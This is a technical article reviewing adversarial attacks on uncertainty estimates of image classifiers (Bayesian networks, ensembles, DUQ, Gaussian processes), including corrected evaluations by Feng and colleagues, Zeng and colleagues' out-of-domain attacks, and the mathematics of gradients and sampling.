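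On MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, FGSM did far less harm than random signs would, as though it had hardly changed the images. The theorem doesn't quite predict this. If the true average gradient were zero, an estimate from 250 samples would still contain some noise. Because FGSM keeps only the signs of that estimate, it should do about as much harm as random signs.

### Averaging on the wrong side of the logarithm

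Feng and colleagues went through the published code and found three faults. One concerns what the attack averages. Let $p_s$ be the probability that posterior sample $s$ gives the correct label, let $\ell_s=-\log p_s$ be its loss, and let $\bar p$ be the mean of the $p_s$. The predicted label depends on the averaged prediction, so the attacker should raise $-\log\bar p$, the loss of the average. The code instead raised the average of the losses. Since $\nabla p_s=-p_s\nabla\ell_s$, the two gradients are

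$$\nabla_x(-\log\bar p)=\sum_s\frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\,\nabla_x\ell_s, \qquad \nabla_x\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\ell_s\Big)=\sum_s\frac1S\,\nabla_x\ell_s .$$

The loss of the average weights each sampled network's gradient by that network's share of the total probability. Two networks with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, whereas the average of the losses gives each a weight of 0.5. The loss is steeper for the network at 0.1, so with equal weights that network dominates the gradient, and most of the attacker's effort goes into a network that is already nearly as wrong as it can be.

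This can reverse the direction of the attack. Suppose a change to the image lowers the first sample's log-odds for the correct label by 2 and raises the second's by 1.

| Image | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Averaged prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| With the change | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 1.03 |
| With the opposite change | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1.63 |

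The change would be a good attack because it lowers the averaged probability of the correct label to 0.39. An attacker who raises the average loss picks the opposite change and makes the prediction slightly more correct.

Attackers call the practice of averaging gradients over random draws expectation over transformation. The identity behind it, which moves the derivative inside the expectation, is valid for both losses. An attacker can therefore apply it without a mistake and still optimise the wrong quantity. Feng and colleagues use the name for attacks on the loss of the average. (With few samples, the logarithm of a sample mean is also slightly biased, a problem that returns with forecasting models.)

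The average loss can be the better choice for an overconfidence attack, which lowers a loss to push all the samples towards one chosen class. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average. Lowering the average loss far enough therefore forces the loss of the average down too, whereas raising it does not guarantee that the loss of the average rises. Suppose three samples give the chosen class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. Under the loss of the average, all three get an equally weak push, measured by the derivative with respect to the log-odds. Under the average loss, the sample at 0.01, which is the one that has to move, gets a push about 100 times as strong as each of the others. This is an advantage of summing a separate loss for each dropout mask, as Carlini and Wagner did, over taking the logarithm of the mean, as Ledda and colleagues did.

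### A second softmax and scores that are too large

Another fault came from a mismatch between two pieces of software. The softmax function turns a network's scores $z_k$ into probabilities $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Standard attack code expects scores and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network has to apply it before averaging and so returns probabilities. The attack code then applies it again. With ten classes, a prediction that is certain, with probability 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, becomes

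$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+9e^0}=\frac{2.718}{11.718}=0.232 .$$

If an attacker measures entropy after this second softmax, the value stays between 2.23 and 2.30, even though the true entropy can fall to zero.

The second softmax does less obvious harm to a label attack. When one class has nearly all the probability, it shrinks the gradient but hardly changes its direction, so it has little effect on FGSM and PGD. It also makes each sample's loss nearly linear in its probability, which partly corrects the fault described above. The second softmax therefore probably wasn't what stopped these attacks, though it could hinder an attack that relies on the size of the gradient.

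The third fault is a better candidate. The trained networks produced very large scores. If the top score leads all others by 110, the other probabilities are around $10^{-48}$. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers that such programs normally use, so the computer stores them as zero, and every derivative of the softmax becomes exactly zero. Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large fraction of the samples and describe the problem as numerical overflow.

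FGSM leaves an image unchanged if its gradient is zero, because the sign of zero is zero, but random noise still changes it. This would explain why noise did more harm than a gradient attack. It also fits the measured accuracies. Feng and colleagues found that the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network reached 95.89% on unaltered MNIST images, almost the same as the 96.0% that Carbone and colleagues had reported under FGSM.

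Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 when computing the attack, which turns a lead of 110 into a lead of 1.1. With two classes, the probability of the wrong one is then 0.25 and has a usable gradient. Dividing the scores also changes the averaged prediction, so the rescaled network is only a surrogate, and they tested the altered images on the original network.

### What the corrected attacks found

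With all three faults corrected, the reported robustness on MNIST disappeared:

| Inference method | Unaltered images | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.89 | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 97.35 | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The columns differ in attack settings as well as in the correction. Carbone and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and 15 steps of PGD, whereas Feng and colleagues report a radius of 0.3 and took 40 steps. A radius of 0.3 is standard for MNIST and enough to break ordinary networks completely. The corrected figures show that gradients can guide an attack on these networks, but part of the drop may come from the larger radius.

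The results at 0.1 in the revised version of the 2022 paper are already less extreme. Bortolussi and colleagues report 86.4% under PGD for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. Their attack formula still averages the gradients of the losses, so these figures may also be too high. Feng and colleagues varied the radius for networks they had trained themselves and found no marked advantage for the Bayesian ones at small radii. Accuracy there depended heavily on the random seed and the training settings.

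They found similar faults in the evaluation of a training penalty that Zhang, Hua and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make Bayesian networks more robust. The evaluation attacked one randomly drawn network instead of the average, and its PGD step was more than ten thousand times the radius, so every step moved each pixel to one end of its allowed range. At a radius of 0.3, correcting the PGD attack lowered accuracy from 3.64% to 0.04%, and correcting FGSM lowered it from 25.30% to 8.63%.

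Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that the mutual information of a dropout network could be used to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. They compared attacked images with unaltered and noisy ones. Their code clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although pixel values ran up to 255. This left the noisy images nearly identical to one another, with very low uncertainty, and made the detector look better than it was. The code also left batch normalisation in training mode, which rescales each image using statistics from its whole batch, so the detector could use this to tell which group an image came from. Feng and colleagues corrected these faults and a double softmax, and found that the detector did no better than chance and that mutual information had no advantage over total entropy.

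Even so, the gradients of this network shrank during a 40-step attack. Feng and colleagues addressed this by first attacking the network with dropout turned off, then starting an attack on the uncertainty from the resulting input. Accuracy fell to 2%.

### Attacking the label and then the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues also designed PGD+, an attack meant to produce both a wrong label and low uncertainty. It spends 40 steps pushing the image away from the label that the network currently predicts, then another 40 lowering the total entropy. Both stages keep the image within $\epsilon$ of the original. Each step uses 10 posterior samples, for a total of 800 network passes per image. Unlike ACE, PGD+ doesn't need the true label. Feng and colleagues found this two-stage sequence more effective than spending all 80 steps on the label alone or on a weighted sum of the two goals.

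They tested it on images, half of them unaltered and half attacked. The model rejected the most uncertain images first, and they averaged its accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the model classifies every unaltered image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly, a perfect detector scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50, and a detector that rejects all the unaltered images first scores 12.5.

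They used the same score for unfamiliar images. Half the test images came from Fashion-MNIST, the network knew only MNIST, and PGD lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar half. Every answer to an unfamiliar image counted as an error. The results on MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, were:

| Inference method | Attacked digits, PGD on the label | Attacked digits, PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, no attack | Unfamiliar images, PGD on the entropy |
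|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| Variational inference over weights | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| Variational inference over functions | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |

Attacking the label alone already made three of the four detectors worse than random rejection. It pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the posterior samples agreed on it, as the longer of Feinman and colleagues' two iterative attacks had done. Adding the second stage strengthened the attack most against the two variational methods and slightly weakened it against dropout. On CIFAR-10, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed too much computation to run, PGD+ brought the three remaining methods to about 20, and the attack on unfamiliar images to about 15.

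Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did noticeably better than the others. With a score of 60.2, it still rejected attacked digits somewhat more often than chance. On Fashion-MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, its score fell to 41.3, which is worse than chance but well above the other methods' 24 to 29. Its labels were no more robust than theirs, since PGD reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 0.57%, about the same as the others.

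One explanation is that a more accurate posterior contains networks that disagree more about strange images, so it is harder for an attacker to make them all confident. Another is that more varied networks give a noisier gradient, and 10 samples per step were too few. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more samples because their attacks already succeeded, and they don't report results with more for this network. The network was also small, with about 100,000 parameters, and they leave open what would happen with larger ones.

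### What is left of the theorem

Feng and colleagues say they dispute the experiments, not the theorem. The theorem still holds in the limit, but it offers an uncertainty estimator very little protection.

Carbone and colleagues' version of the theorem is also weaker than it looks. The usual losses cannot be negative, so a network with exactly zero loss at an image is at a minimum there, and the gradient of its loss is zero without any averaging. Bortolussi and colleagues' version avoids this problem because it concerns the gradient of the network's output, which need not be zero for any single network.

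Both versions apply only on the data manifold, and an attack leaves the manifold with its first step. To see how this affects uncertainty, take a linear classifier with two classes and an image whose score is 3, which gives the top class a probability of 0.95. Suppose 100 pixels near the border are black, with value 0, in every training image. The training data then provide no information about the weights of these pixels, so each weight's posterior equals its prior, say a standard normal distribution. At the original image, the average gradient for each of these pixels is exactly zero.

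Raising each of them by 0.3 adds a random term with mean 0 and variance $100\times 0.3^2=9$ to the score. The average score is still 3, so the label does not change, but the posterior samples now disagree and the averaged probability of the top class falls to about 0.8. Under the 0.9 rule, the classifier now rejects an image that it used to accept. This is an underconfidence attack, and it succeeds without a gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the mean of the slope vanishes but its variance generally does not. The disagreement between samples comes from that variance.

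### How many samples

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyse the attacker's posterior samples and the defender's separately. For two classes and a linear model, let $m$ be the correct class's lead in score under the defender's samples, $g$ the gradient of that lead, and $\alpha$ the angle between the attacker's change $\delta$ and $-g$. The attack fails exactly when

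$$m > \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\alpha .$$

With the same samples on both sides, the attacker could make $\alpha$ zero. With different ones, the attacker's direction is partly noise. If the mean gradient has length $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and the variances of its components add up to $v$, the cosine between an estimate from $S$ samples and the true mean gradient is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+v/S}} .$$

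Däubener and Fischer report gradient lengths and standard deviations for two networks with the same architecture on Fashion-MNIST. One is a Bayesian network trained by variational inference. The other, which they call an infinite mixture, also has random weights but was trained by maximum likelihood, and its samples disagree more. Putting their averages into the formula gives rough estimates of the cosine:

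| Samples in the attack | Bayesian network | Infinite mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The infinite mixture needs about ten times as many samples as the first network for an equally accurate direction. Ten samples in a one-step attack would be reasonable for the first network but far too few for the infinite mixture, which might then look more robust than it is. In the experiments, accuracy under attack fell for every model as the attacker used more samples. Däubener and Fischer add that an attack with many steps needs fewer samples per step because it draws new ones each time. A PGD attack with 40 steps and 10 samples per step uses 400 samples in total.

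The defender gains little by using more samples. The attacker fixes $\delta$ before the defender draws, so $\delta$ is independent of the defender's samples, and the expected change in the lead is $\mathbb{E}[g]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\delta]$ however many samples the defender uses. Däubener and Fischer attacked with 100 samples and varied the number of defender samples from 1 to 100. The Bayesian network's accuracy under attack rose from 35.8% to 36.5%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.0% to 85.2%. A dropout network on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.6% to 42.8% under attack. The infinite mixture changed most, from 44.7% to 48.0%.

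They also argue that an attacker can never fully cancel the effect of randomness, because the defender's new draws keep $\alpha$ above zero even if the attacker uses infinitely many samples. But by their own calculation, in the linear case, this attacker reduces the lead on average by exactly as much as if the defender used the full average with no randomness. The remaining noise makes the attack fail on some images where it would have succeeded, and succeed on others where it would have failed.

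These results concern labels, but the number of samples has a larger effect on the uncertainty. Suppose half the posterior gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other half gives (0.1, 0.9). A defender who draws one sample reports an entropy of 0.33 and passes the 0.9 rule every time. With two samples the expected entropy is 0.51, and with very many it approaches 0.69. Drawing few samples therefore makes a model look more confident even without an attack, so an evaluator comparing two attacks has to keep the defender's number of samples fixed.

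### Large ensembles without large memory

Backpropagating through an average of 1,000 posterior samples seems to require the stored intermediate values of 1,000 networks. An attacker can avoid this. Let $\bar p$ now be the averaged vector of class probabilities, $L(\bar p)$ any differentiable objective, and $J_s$ the derivatives of sample $s$'s probabilities with respect to the image. The chain rule gives

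$$\nabla_x L(\bar p)=\frac1S\sum_s J_s^\top u, \qquad u=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\bar p} .$$

The vector $u$ has one number per class and is the same for every sample. The attacker first runs all the networks, storing only the running average, and computes $u$ from the result. The attacker then runs each network again with the same weights, backpropagates $u$ through it, adds the result to a running total and discards the stored values before loading the next network. This gives the exact gradient while storing intermediate values for only one network at a time, but it requires one extra forward pass per sample.

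Summing gradients in a single pass, without knowing the average in advance, is exact when $u$ does not depend on $\bar p$, that is, when the objective is linear in the outputs being averaged. Däubener and Fischer give an example of such an objective, the lead over one fixed wrong class. Cross-entropy is not linear, so summing the gradients of each network's own cross-entropy optimizes the average of the losses instead of the loss of the average.

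For a single label $y$ there is still a one-pass solution. The attacker keeps two totals, one of the probabilities and one of their gradients, and divides at the end:

$$\nabla_x(-\log\bar p_y)=-\frac{\sum_s\nabla_x p_{s,y}}{\sum_s p_{s,y}} .$$

When $u$ is the entropy, the attacker needs the two-pass method or a separate gradient total for each class, because $u$ contains the logarithm of every averaged probability. The same is true when $u$ is the variance, because each network's gradient then depends on how far its output is from the mean. Both passes must use the same networks, so an attacker on a dropout model must save the masks or the random seed.

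## Out-of-domain images: replacing a threshold and an argmax with a loss

An attacker can differentiate an average over posterior samples but not a threshold's yes-or-no output. Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat the 0.9 rule with images from outside the training domain, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. They attacked four kinds of estimator. Two, deep ensembles and the distance-based classifier DUQ, are deterministic and differentiable until the rule is applied. The other two use Gaussian processes and need further changes, which later sections describe.

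### The printed objective and the intended one

Zeng and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\Big[\arg\max\{f_\theta(x+\delta)\}\ge\tau\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon ,$$

where $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the vector of class probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.9 in their experiments. This formula has two slips. An argmax returns the number of a class, say 7, and comparing 7 with 0.9 means nothing. The threshold applies to the maximum, as it does in their own definition of the rejection rate. The attacker also wants the condition in the brackets to be true, so minimising it goes the wrong way. What they mean is

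$$\text{find } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon \text{ such that } \max_y\, p(y\mid x+\delta)\ge\tau .$$

The first slip matters because Zeng and colleagues justify their surrogate loss by pointing out that the argmax has no derivative, but the corrected problem contains no argmax. Its gradient is zero because the comparison with $\tau$ gives the same result for a rejected letter and for every image close to it, so PGD returns the letter unaltered.

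An attacker can drop the threshold comparison and raise the top probability directly. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) and *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) already use attacks that maximise confidence, the second with 500 steps and five random restarts.

### Cross-entropy towards the model's own prediction

Zeng and colleagues instead use the loss of the stabilising attack, which pushes the image towards the model's own top class. Their procedure for an image $x$ is:

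1. Run the model on $x$ and take its top class, $\hat y$, as the label.
2. Compute the loss at the current image $x'$, which starts out equal to $x$. For cross-entropy this is $-\log p(\hat y\mid x')$.
3. Take a PGD step that lowers the loss: a signed step, then the projection back to within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the last image.

Step 1 still uses the argmax, but only to choose a label. The attacker then treats that label as a constant, so the attack doesn't need to differentiate through the argmax.

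A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a cross-entropy of $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$, so any image that brings the loss down to 0.105 passes the threshold. A letter with a top probability of 0.50 starts at a loss of 0.69. An image can also pass as another class while its loss towards $\hat y$ stays high.

Cross-entropy falls whenever the probability of $\hat y$ rises, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\big(-\log p_{\hat y}\big)=-\frac{\nabla_x\, p_{\hat y}}{p_{\hat y}} .$$

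Since $p_{\hat y}$ is positive, the gradient of the cross-entropy has the same signs as the gradient of $-p_{\hat y}$. With signed steps, minimising the cross-entropy is therefore the same attack as maximising the probability, apart from rounding errors.

For a single softmax network, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the target's score is $-(1-p_{\hat y})$. Its size is 0.5 when the target's probability is 0.5, 0.1 at 0.9, and 0.001 at 0.999, so the gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds. This is mostly harmless here, because PGD doesn't use the gradient's size and the image has already passed by the time the probability reaches 0.9. The small gradient would slow down an optimiser that uses its size, and PGD would stop if the computer rounded the probability to exactly 1.

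The fading is a bigger problem in an ensemble, where $p_{\hat y}$ is an average over the networks. For five networks to average 0.9, each must give the class a probability of at least 0.5, so a single network that gives it less can block the attack. As with posterior samples, the loss of the average has almost no gradient through a network that is confident in another class. Summing the networks' separate losses avoids this.

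Two details of the procedure could also weaken the attack. First, it returns the last image, which may not be the best one. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* takes a step only if the step improves the objective, reduces the step size otherwise, and keeps the best image found. Second, the projection as printed limits only the distance from $x$, so a black background pixel with value 0 could end up at $-0.1$, which is outside the valid range. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* requires every altered pixel to stay between 0 and 1.

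### A fixed label or a new one at each step

Zeng and colleagues define $\hat y$ in their text as the model's prediction for the unaltered image. Their printed algorithm computes $\hat y$ inside the loop, but they don't specify there which image the probabilities belong to. If it is the original image, every step repeats the same calculation and the label never changes, whereas if it is the current image, the label can change during the attack. In their later paper, Ledda and colleagues restate the attack as one minimisation towards the predicted label, which fits a fixed label better.

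The two versions differ when two classes have similar probabilities. Suppose the model gives an image probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.38 for dog and 0.22 for everything else. A step that raises "cat" may raise "dog" even more, because the two share many features, and the probabilities might become 0.42, 0.43 and 0.15. The attacker then keeps raising "cat" if the label is fixed, but switches to "dog" if it is recomputed.

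If the attacker recomputes the label at each step, the method is exactly PGD on the top probability, which is the direct attack on confidence. Each step follows the gradient of whichever class is currently most probable. The attack can switch to a class that turns out to be easier, but near a tie it can waste steps raising first one class and then the other. Fixing the label avoids this but may keep the attacker on a bad class. With a single step, the two methods are identical.

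### When the nearest class is a poor target

Zeng and colleagues call their attack untargeted. They argue that the top class is the closest, so the path to it is shorter than the path to a class the attacker picks. An earlier attack on unfamiliar images, in *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), picks a target class, partly because such images have no true label to move away from.

The top class is often a good choice, but it may not be the one that can reach 0.9 within the radius. Suppose a model has three classes, each with a linear score. The first two classes are similar, and no allowed change can shift the difference between their scores by more than 1. The third is unlike both, and an allowed change can shift its score by up to 4 relative to either.

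| Class | Starting score | Starting probability | Probability the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.40 | at most 0.74 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.36 | at most 0.71 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.24 | at least 0.90 |

An attack on the class the model already predicts would end below the threshold no matter how many steps it took, so the model would look robust. The third class starts last but crosses the threshold, because the attacker can separate it from the other two at once. A failed attack with a fixed label is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker has also tried the other classes. With ten classes, trying them all takes ten times as much computation.

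Another option is to use no target. *HALO* (2025) attacks softmax-based detectors by moving the model's probabilities away from a uniform distribution, using the cross-entropy between the two as the loss. An attacker can also increase this loss by driving the probability of one class towards zero. Probabilities of (0.500, 0.499, 0.001) give a loss of 2.77, compared with 2.03 for (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), but only the second set reaches a threshold of 0.9.

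### DUQ and its distances

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It has no softmax. The network turns an image into a feature vector $f_\theta(x)$, and each class $c$ has a matrix $W_c$ and a centroid $e_c$, a running average of the transformed features of that class's training images. The kernel value

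$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac1n\lVert W_c f_\theta(x)-e_c\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

is 1 when the features sit exactly on the centroid and falls towards 0 as they move away. Here $n$ is the length of the centroid and $\sigma$ sets how fast the value falls. With $\sigma=0.1$, which van Amersfoort and colleagues used, a mean squared distance of 0.01 gives 0.61 and one of 0.04 gives 0.14.

DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value, and its uncertainty depends on how large that value is. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes this uncertainty as $1-\max_c K_c(x)$, and *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty, also uses the kernel distance as DUQ's only uncertainty measure. The kernel values don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be near zero, which is how DUQ indicates that an image fits none of its classes.

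DUQ has a gradient from image to kernel value, and its training helps preserve it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues worried that a network might map very different images to the same features, so they added a penalty that keeps the length of the gradient of $\sum_c K_c$ near 1. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN, photographs of house numbers, as the unfamiliar data, the penalty raised the detection AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927.

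A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the absolute derivatives in a gradient of length 1 can add up to as much as $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$. If the penalty and the attack use the same pixel scale, changing each number by 0.016 could shift the sum of the kernel values by up to 0.89 in the linear approximation, almost the full range of a single kernel value. The slope at an unfamiliar image may be much smaller, though, because the penalty applies only at training images.

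The gradient can vanish in practice very far from a centroid. With $\sigma=0.1$, a 32-bit kernel value rounds to zero when the mean squared distance exceeds about 2.1. An attacker can avoid this by minimising the squared distance directly, which equals $-\log K_c$ up to a constant factor.

### Turning distances into probabilities

The 0.9 rule and the entropy both require probabilities, so Zeng and colleagues normalised the distances into a distribution over the classes. They don't give the formula. The simplest candidate is to divide each kernel value by the sum of all the kernel values, which is equivalent to applying a softmax to their logarithms. They can't have applied a softmax to the kernel values themselves, because with ten classes the top probability would never exceed 0.232, and 22% of the attacked letters reached 0.9.

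Dividing by the sum discards the absolute distance to the nearest centroid and keeps only how it compares with the distances to the other centroids. In the table below, every kernel value after the second is zero.

| Image | Largest kernel value | Second | Top probability after dividing by the sum | DUQ's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| After moving away from both centroids | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
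| After moving towards the first centroid | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

The second image passes the 0.9 rule although DUQ's own uncertainty has gone up. The third is the one that an attacker on DUQ's own measure would want, but the rule rejects it. Cross-entropy on the normalised values can lead to the wrong one of the two, because it splits into

$$-\log\frac{K_{\hat y}}{\sum_c K_c}=-\log K_{\hat y}+\log\sum_c K_c ,$$

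and the attacker can lower the second term by moving away from every centroid.

DUQ's training loss would be a better surrogate for its own uncertainty. It sums a binary cross-entropy over the classes, so with $\hat y$ as the label it is $-\log K_{\hat y}-\sum_{c\ne\hat y}\log(1-K_c)$. For the three images in the table, the loss is 0.73, 1.22 and 0.27, which is the same order as DUQ's own uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues don't specify which version of the loss they used on DUQ. They measured only the normalised probabilities, so their results show how often an attacker can get past a threshold on those probabilities and may not carry over to a system that thresholds the distance.

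Ledda and colleagues attacked the distance directly in 2023 by moving the features towards the nearest centroid, although their formula mistakenly minimises the kernel, which would move the features away. They argue that DUQ is easy to attack on familiar images, because pulling the features towards another class's centroid also lowers the uncertainty.

*HALO* reports a similar mismatch for a detector based on the relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. A softmax-based loss doesn't match that detector, but it still lowered the AUROC significantly. So an attack with a mismatched surrogate can prove that an estimator is vulnerable. If the attack fails, the mismatch is one of the first things to check.

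### Results at the smallest radii

Zeng and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and attacked images from NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many fonts. In the second, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked images from SVHN, which contains house numbers. The attack had 10 steps, with a radius of 0.1 for NotMNIST and 0.016 (about 4/255) for SVHN.

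They also tested ensembles of adversarially trained networks, with two training radii for each dataset. The last column of the table shows the drop in the rejection rate divided by the rate before the attack. This is the net share of initially rejected images that were accepted after the attack.

| Unfamiliar images | Estimator | Mean entropy, before and after | Rejected before | Rejected after | Net share let through |
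|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST | Ensemble | 0.42, 0.26 | 44% | 26% | 41% |
| NotMNIST | Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.1 | 0.65, 0.49 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| NotMNIST | Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.2 | 0.72, 0.58 | 65% | 52% | 20% |
| NotMNIST | DUQ | 1.29, 1.02 | 98% | 78% | 20% |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 0.45, 0.34 | 53% | 43% | 19% |
| SVHN | Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.016 | 1.01, 0.65 | 93% | 65% | 30% |
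| SVHN | Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.031 | 1.30, 1.03 | 98% | 90% | 8% |
| SVHN | DUQ | 1.32, 0.56 | 100% | 72% | 28% |

Zeng and colleagues report some of these results in two tables, and one figure differs between them. For the ordinary ensemble on SVHN, the rejection rate after the attack is 39% in the other table, which would raise the value in the last column from 19% to 26%.

The attack lowered both the entropy and the rejection rate in every row. Zeng and colleagues call this catastrophic failure, which is too strong for these rows, since most of the rejected images stayed rejected. On SVHN, DUQ's entropy fell by more than half while 72% of the images remained below the threshold, though many of them had probably moved a good part of the way toward it.

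The ensembles in this table also faced a weaker attack than DUQ did. Zeng and colleagues had trained the adversarial ensembles with FGSM, which takes one step, so they attacked all the ensembles with a single step to compare them fairly. This is fair only among the ensembles, because a comparison between an ensemble and DUQ reflects the number of steps as well as the estimator. A real attacker also doesn't have to copy the defender's training method. The single step probably explains much of the contrast with the 2023 experiments by Ledda and colleagues, in which 150 steps removed nearly all the variance of an ensemble. Even the ten steps used on DUQ may be too few, since *Better the Devil you Know* reports that its attacks on unfamiliar images usually converged within 100 steps.

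Adversarial training raised the rejection rate both before and after the attack. It also reduced the share of letters that got through, but on SVHN a larger share got through the network trained at 0.016 than through the ordinary ensemble. Adversarially trained networks are underconfident, which would produce high rejection rates on any images, including familiar ones.

Zeng and colleagues report rejection rates only for unfamiliar images, so we cannot tell how many digits or CIFAR-10 photographs each model would have rejected at a threshold of 0.9. A model that rejected everything would score 100% before and after any attack. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each model, so that it rejects at most 1% of the familiar images it classifies correctly. With thresholds chosen that way, the ensemble that went from 98% to 90% might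 have started with a much lower rejection rate, and the ordinary ensemble, which accepted 56% of the letters without any attack, with a higher one.

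## Gaussian process classifiers with a closed-form gradient

A Gaussian process compares an input with every training example, whereas DUQ compares an image's features with one centroid per class. An attacker can differentiate the formulas for the Gaussian process's mean and variance by hand, without drawing random samples. However, the gradient fades to zero far from the training data, which can make it useless.

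### A mean and a variance for every input

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the score of each input as random, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the scores of two inputs go together. The squared-exponential kernel, also known as the RBF kernel, has the same form as DUQ's:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The lengthscale $\ell$ does the job of DUQ's $\sigma$ and sets how fast the value falls as two inputs move apart.

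Suppose the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ have labels $y_i$ of $-1$ or $+1$, and treat the labels for now as exact measurements of the score. The score at a new input $x$ then has a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs. Researchers call this score latent because nobody observes it at new inputs.

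Only $\mathbf{k}(x)$ changes with the input, so both gradients take one line each:

$$\nabla\mu=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i)\,\frac{x_i-x}{\ell^2},\qquad \nabla v=-2\sum_i b_i(x)\,k(x,x_i)\,\frac{x_i-x}{\ell^2},$$

with $a=K^{-1}y$ and $b(x)=K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$. Each term points towards or away from one training input, and the kernel value multiplies every term.

For example, with a single feature, a lengthscale of 1, and two training points at $-1$ and $+1$, each labeled with its own position, the mean is $1.16\,(e^{-(x-1)^2/2}-e^{-(x+1)^2/2})$.

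| Input | Mean | Slope of mean | Variance | Slope of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.18 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.31 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.000004 | −0.00002 | 1.00 | about $10^{-10}$ |

The variance is zero at a training point and rises to 1 far from both training points. Adding another training point can only lower it. *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) uses this fact to bound an attacker's chance of success.

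### From the latent score to a label

A Gaussian process classifier learns from class labels rather than direct measurements of the score. It passes the score through a squashing function $\sigma$, which turns any number into a probability, so the exact distribution of the score given the labels is not normal. The Laplace approximation replaces this distribution with a normal one centered on its peak. The mean is still a weighted sum of kernel values, with different weights, so its gradient has the same form.

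The probability of class $+1$ is then an average over the possible scores:

$$p(x)=\int \sigma(f)\,\mathcal{N}\big(f;\mu(x),v(x)\big)\,df .$$

If $\sigma$ is the cumulative normal function $\Phi$, the integral equals $\Phi(z)$ with $z=\mu/\sqrt{1+v}$. For the logistic function, the integral has no closed form, so software approximates it. The label is $+1$ if $p$ is above 0.5, and this threshold, like any other, has a zero gradient.

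An attacker who only wants to change the label can skip both the threshold and the integral. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) points out that the variance pulls $p$ towards 0.5 but never across it. The label therefore depends only on the sign of the mean $\mu$, so the attacker can follow $\nabla\mu$.

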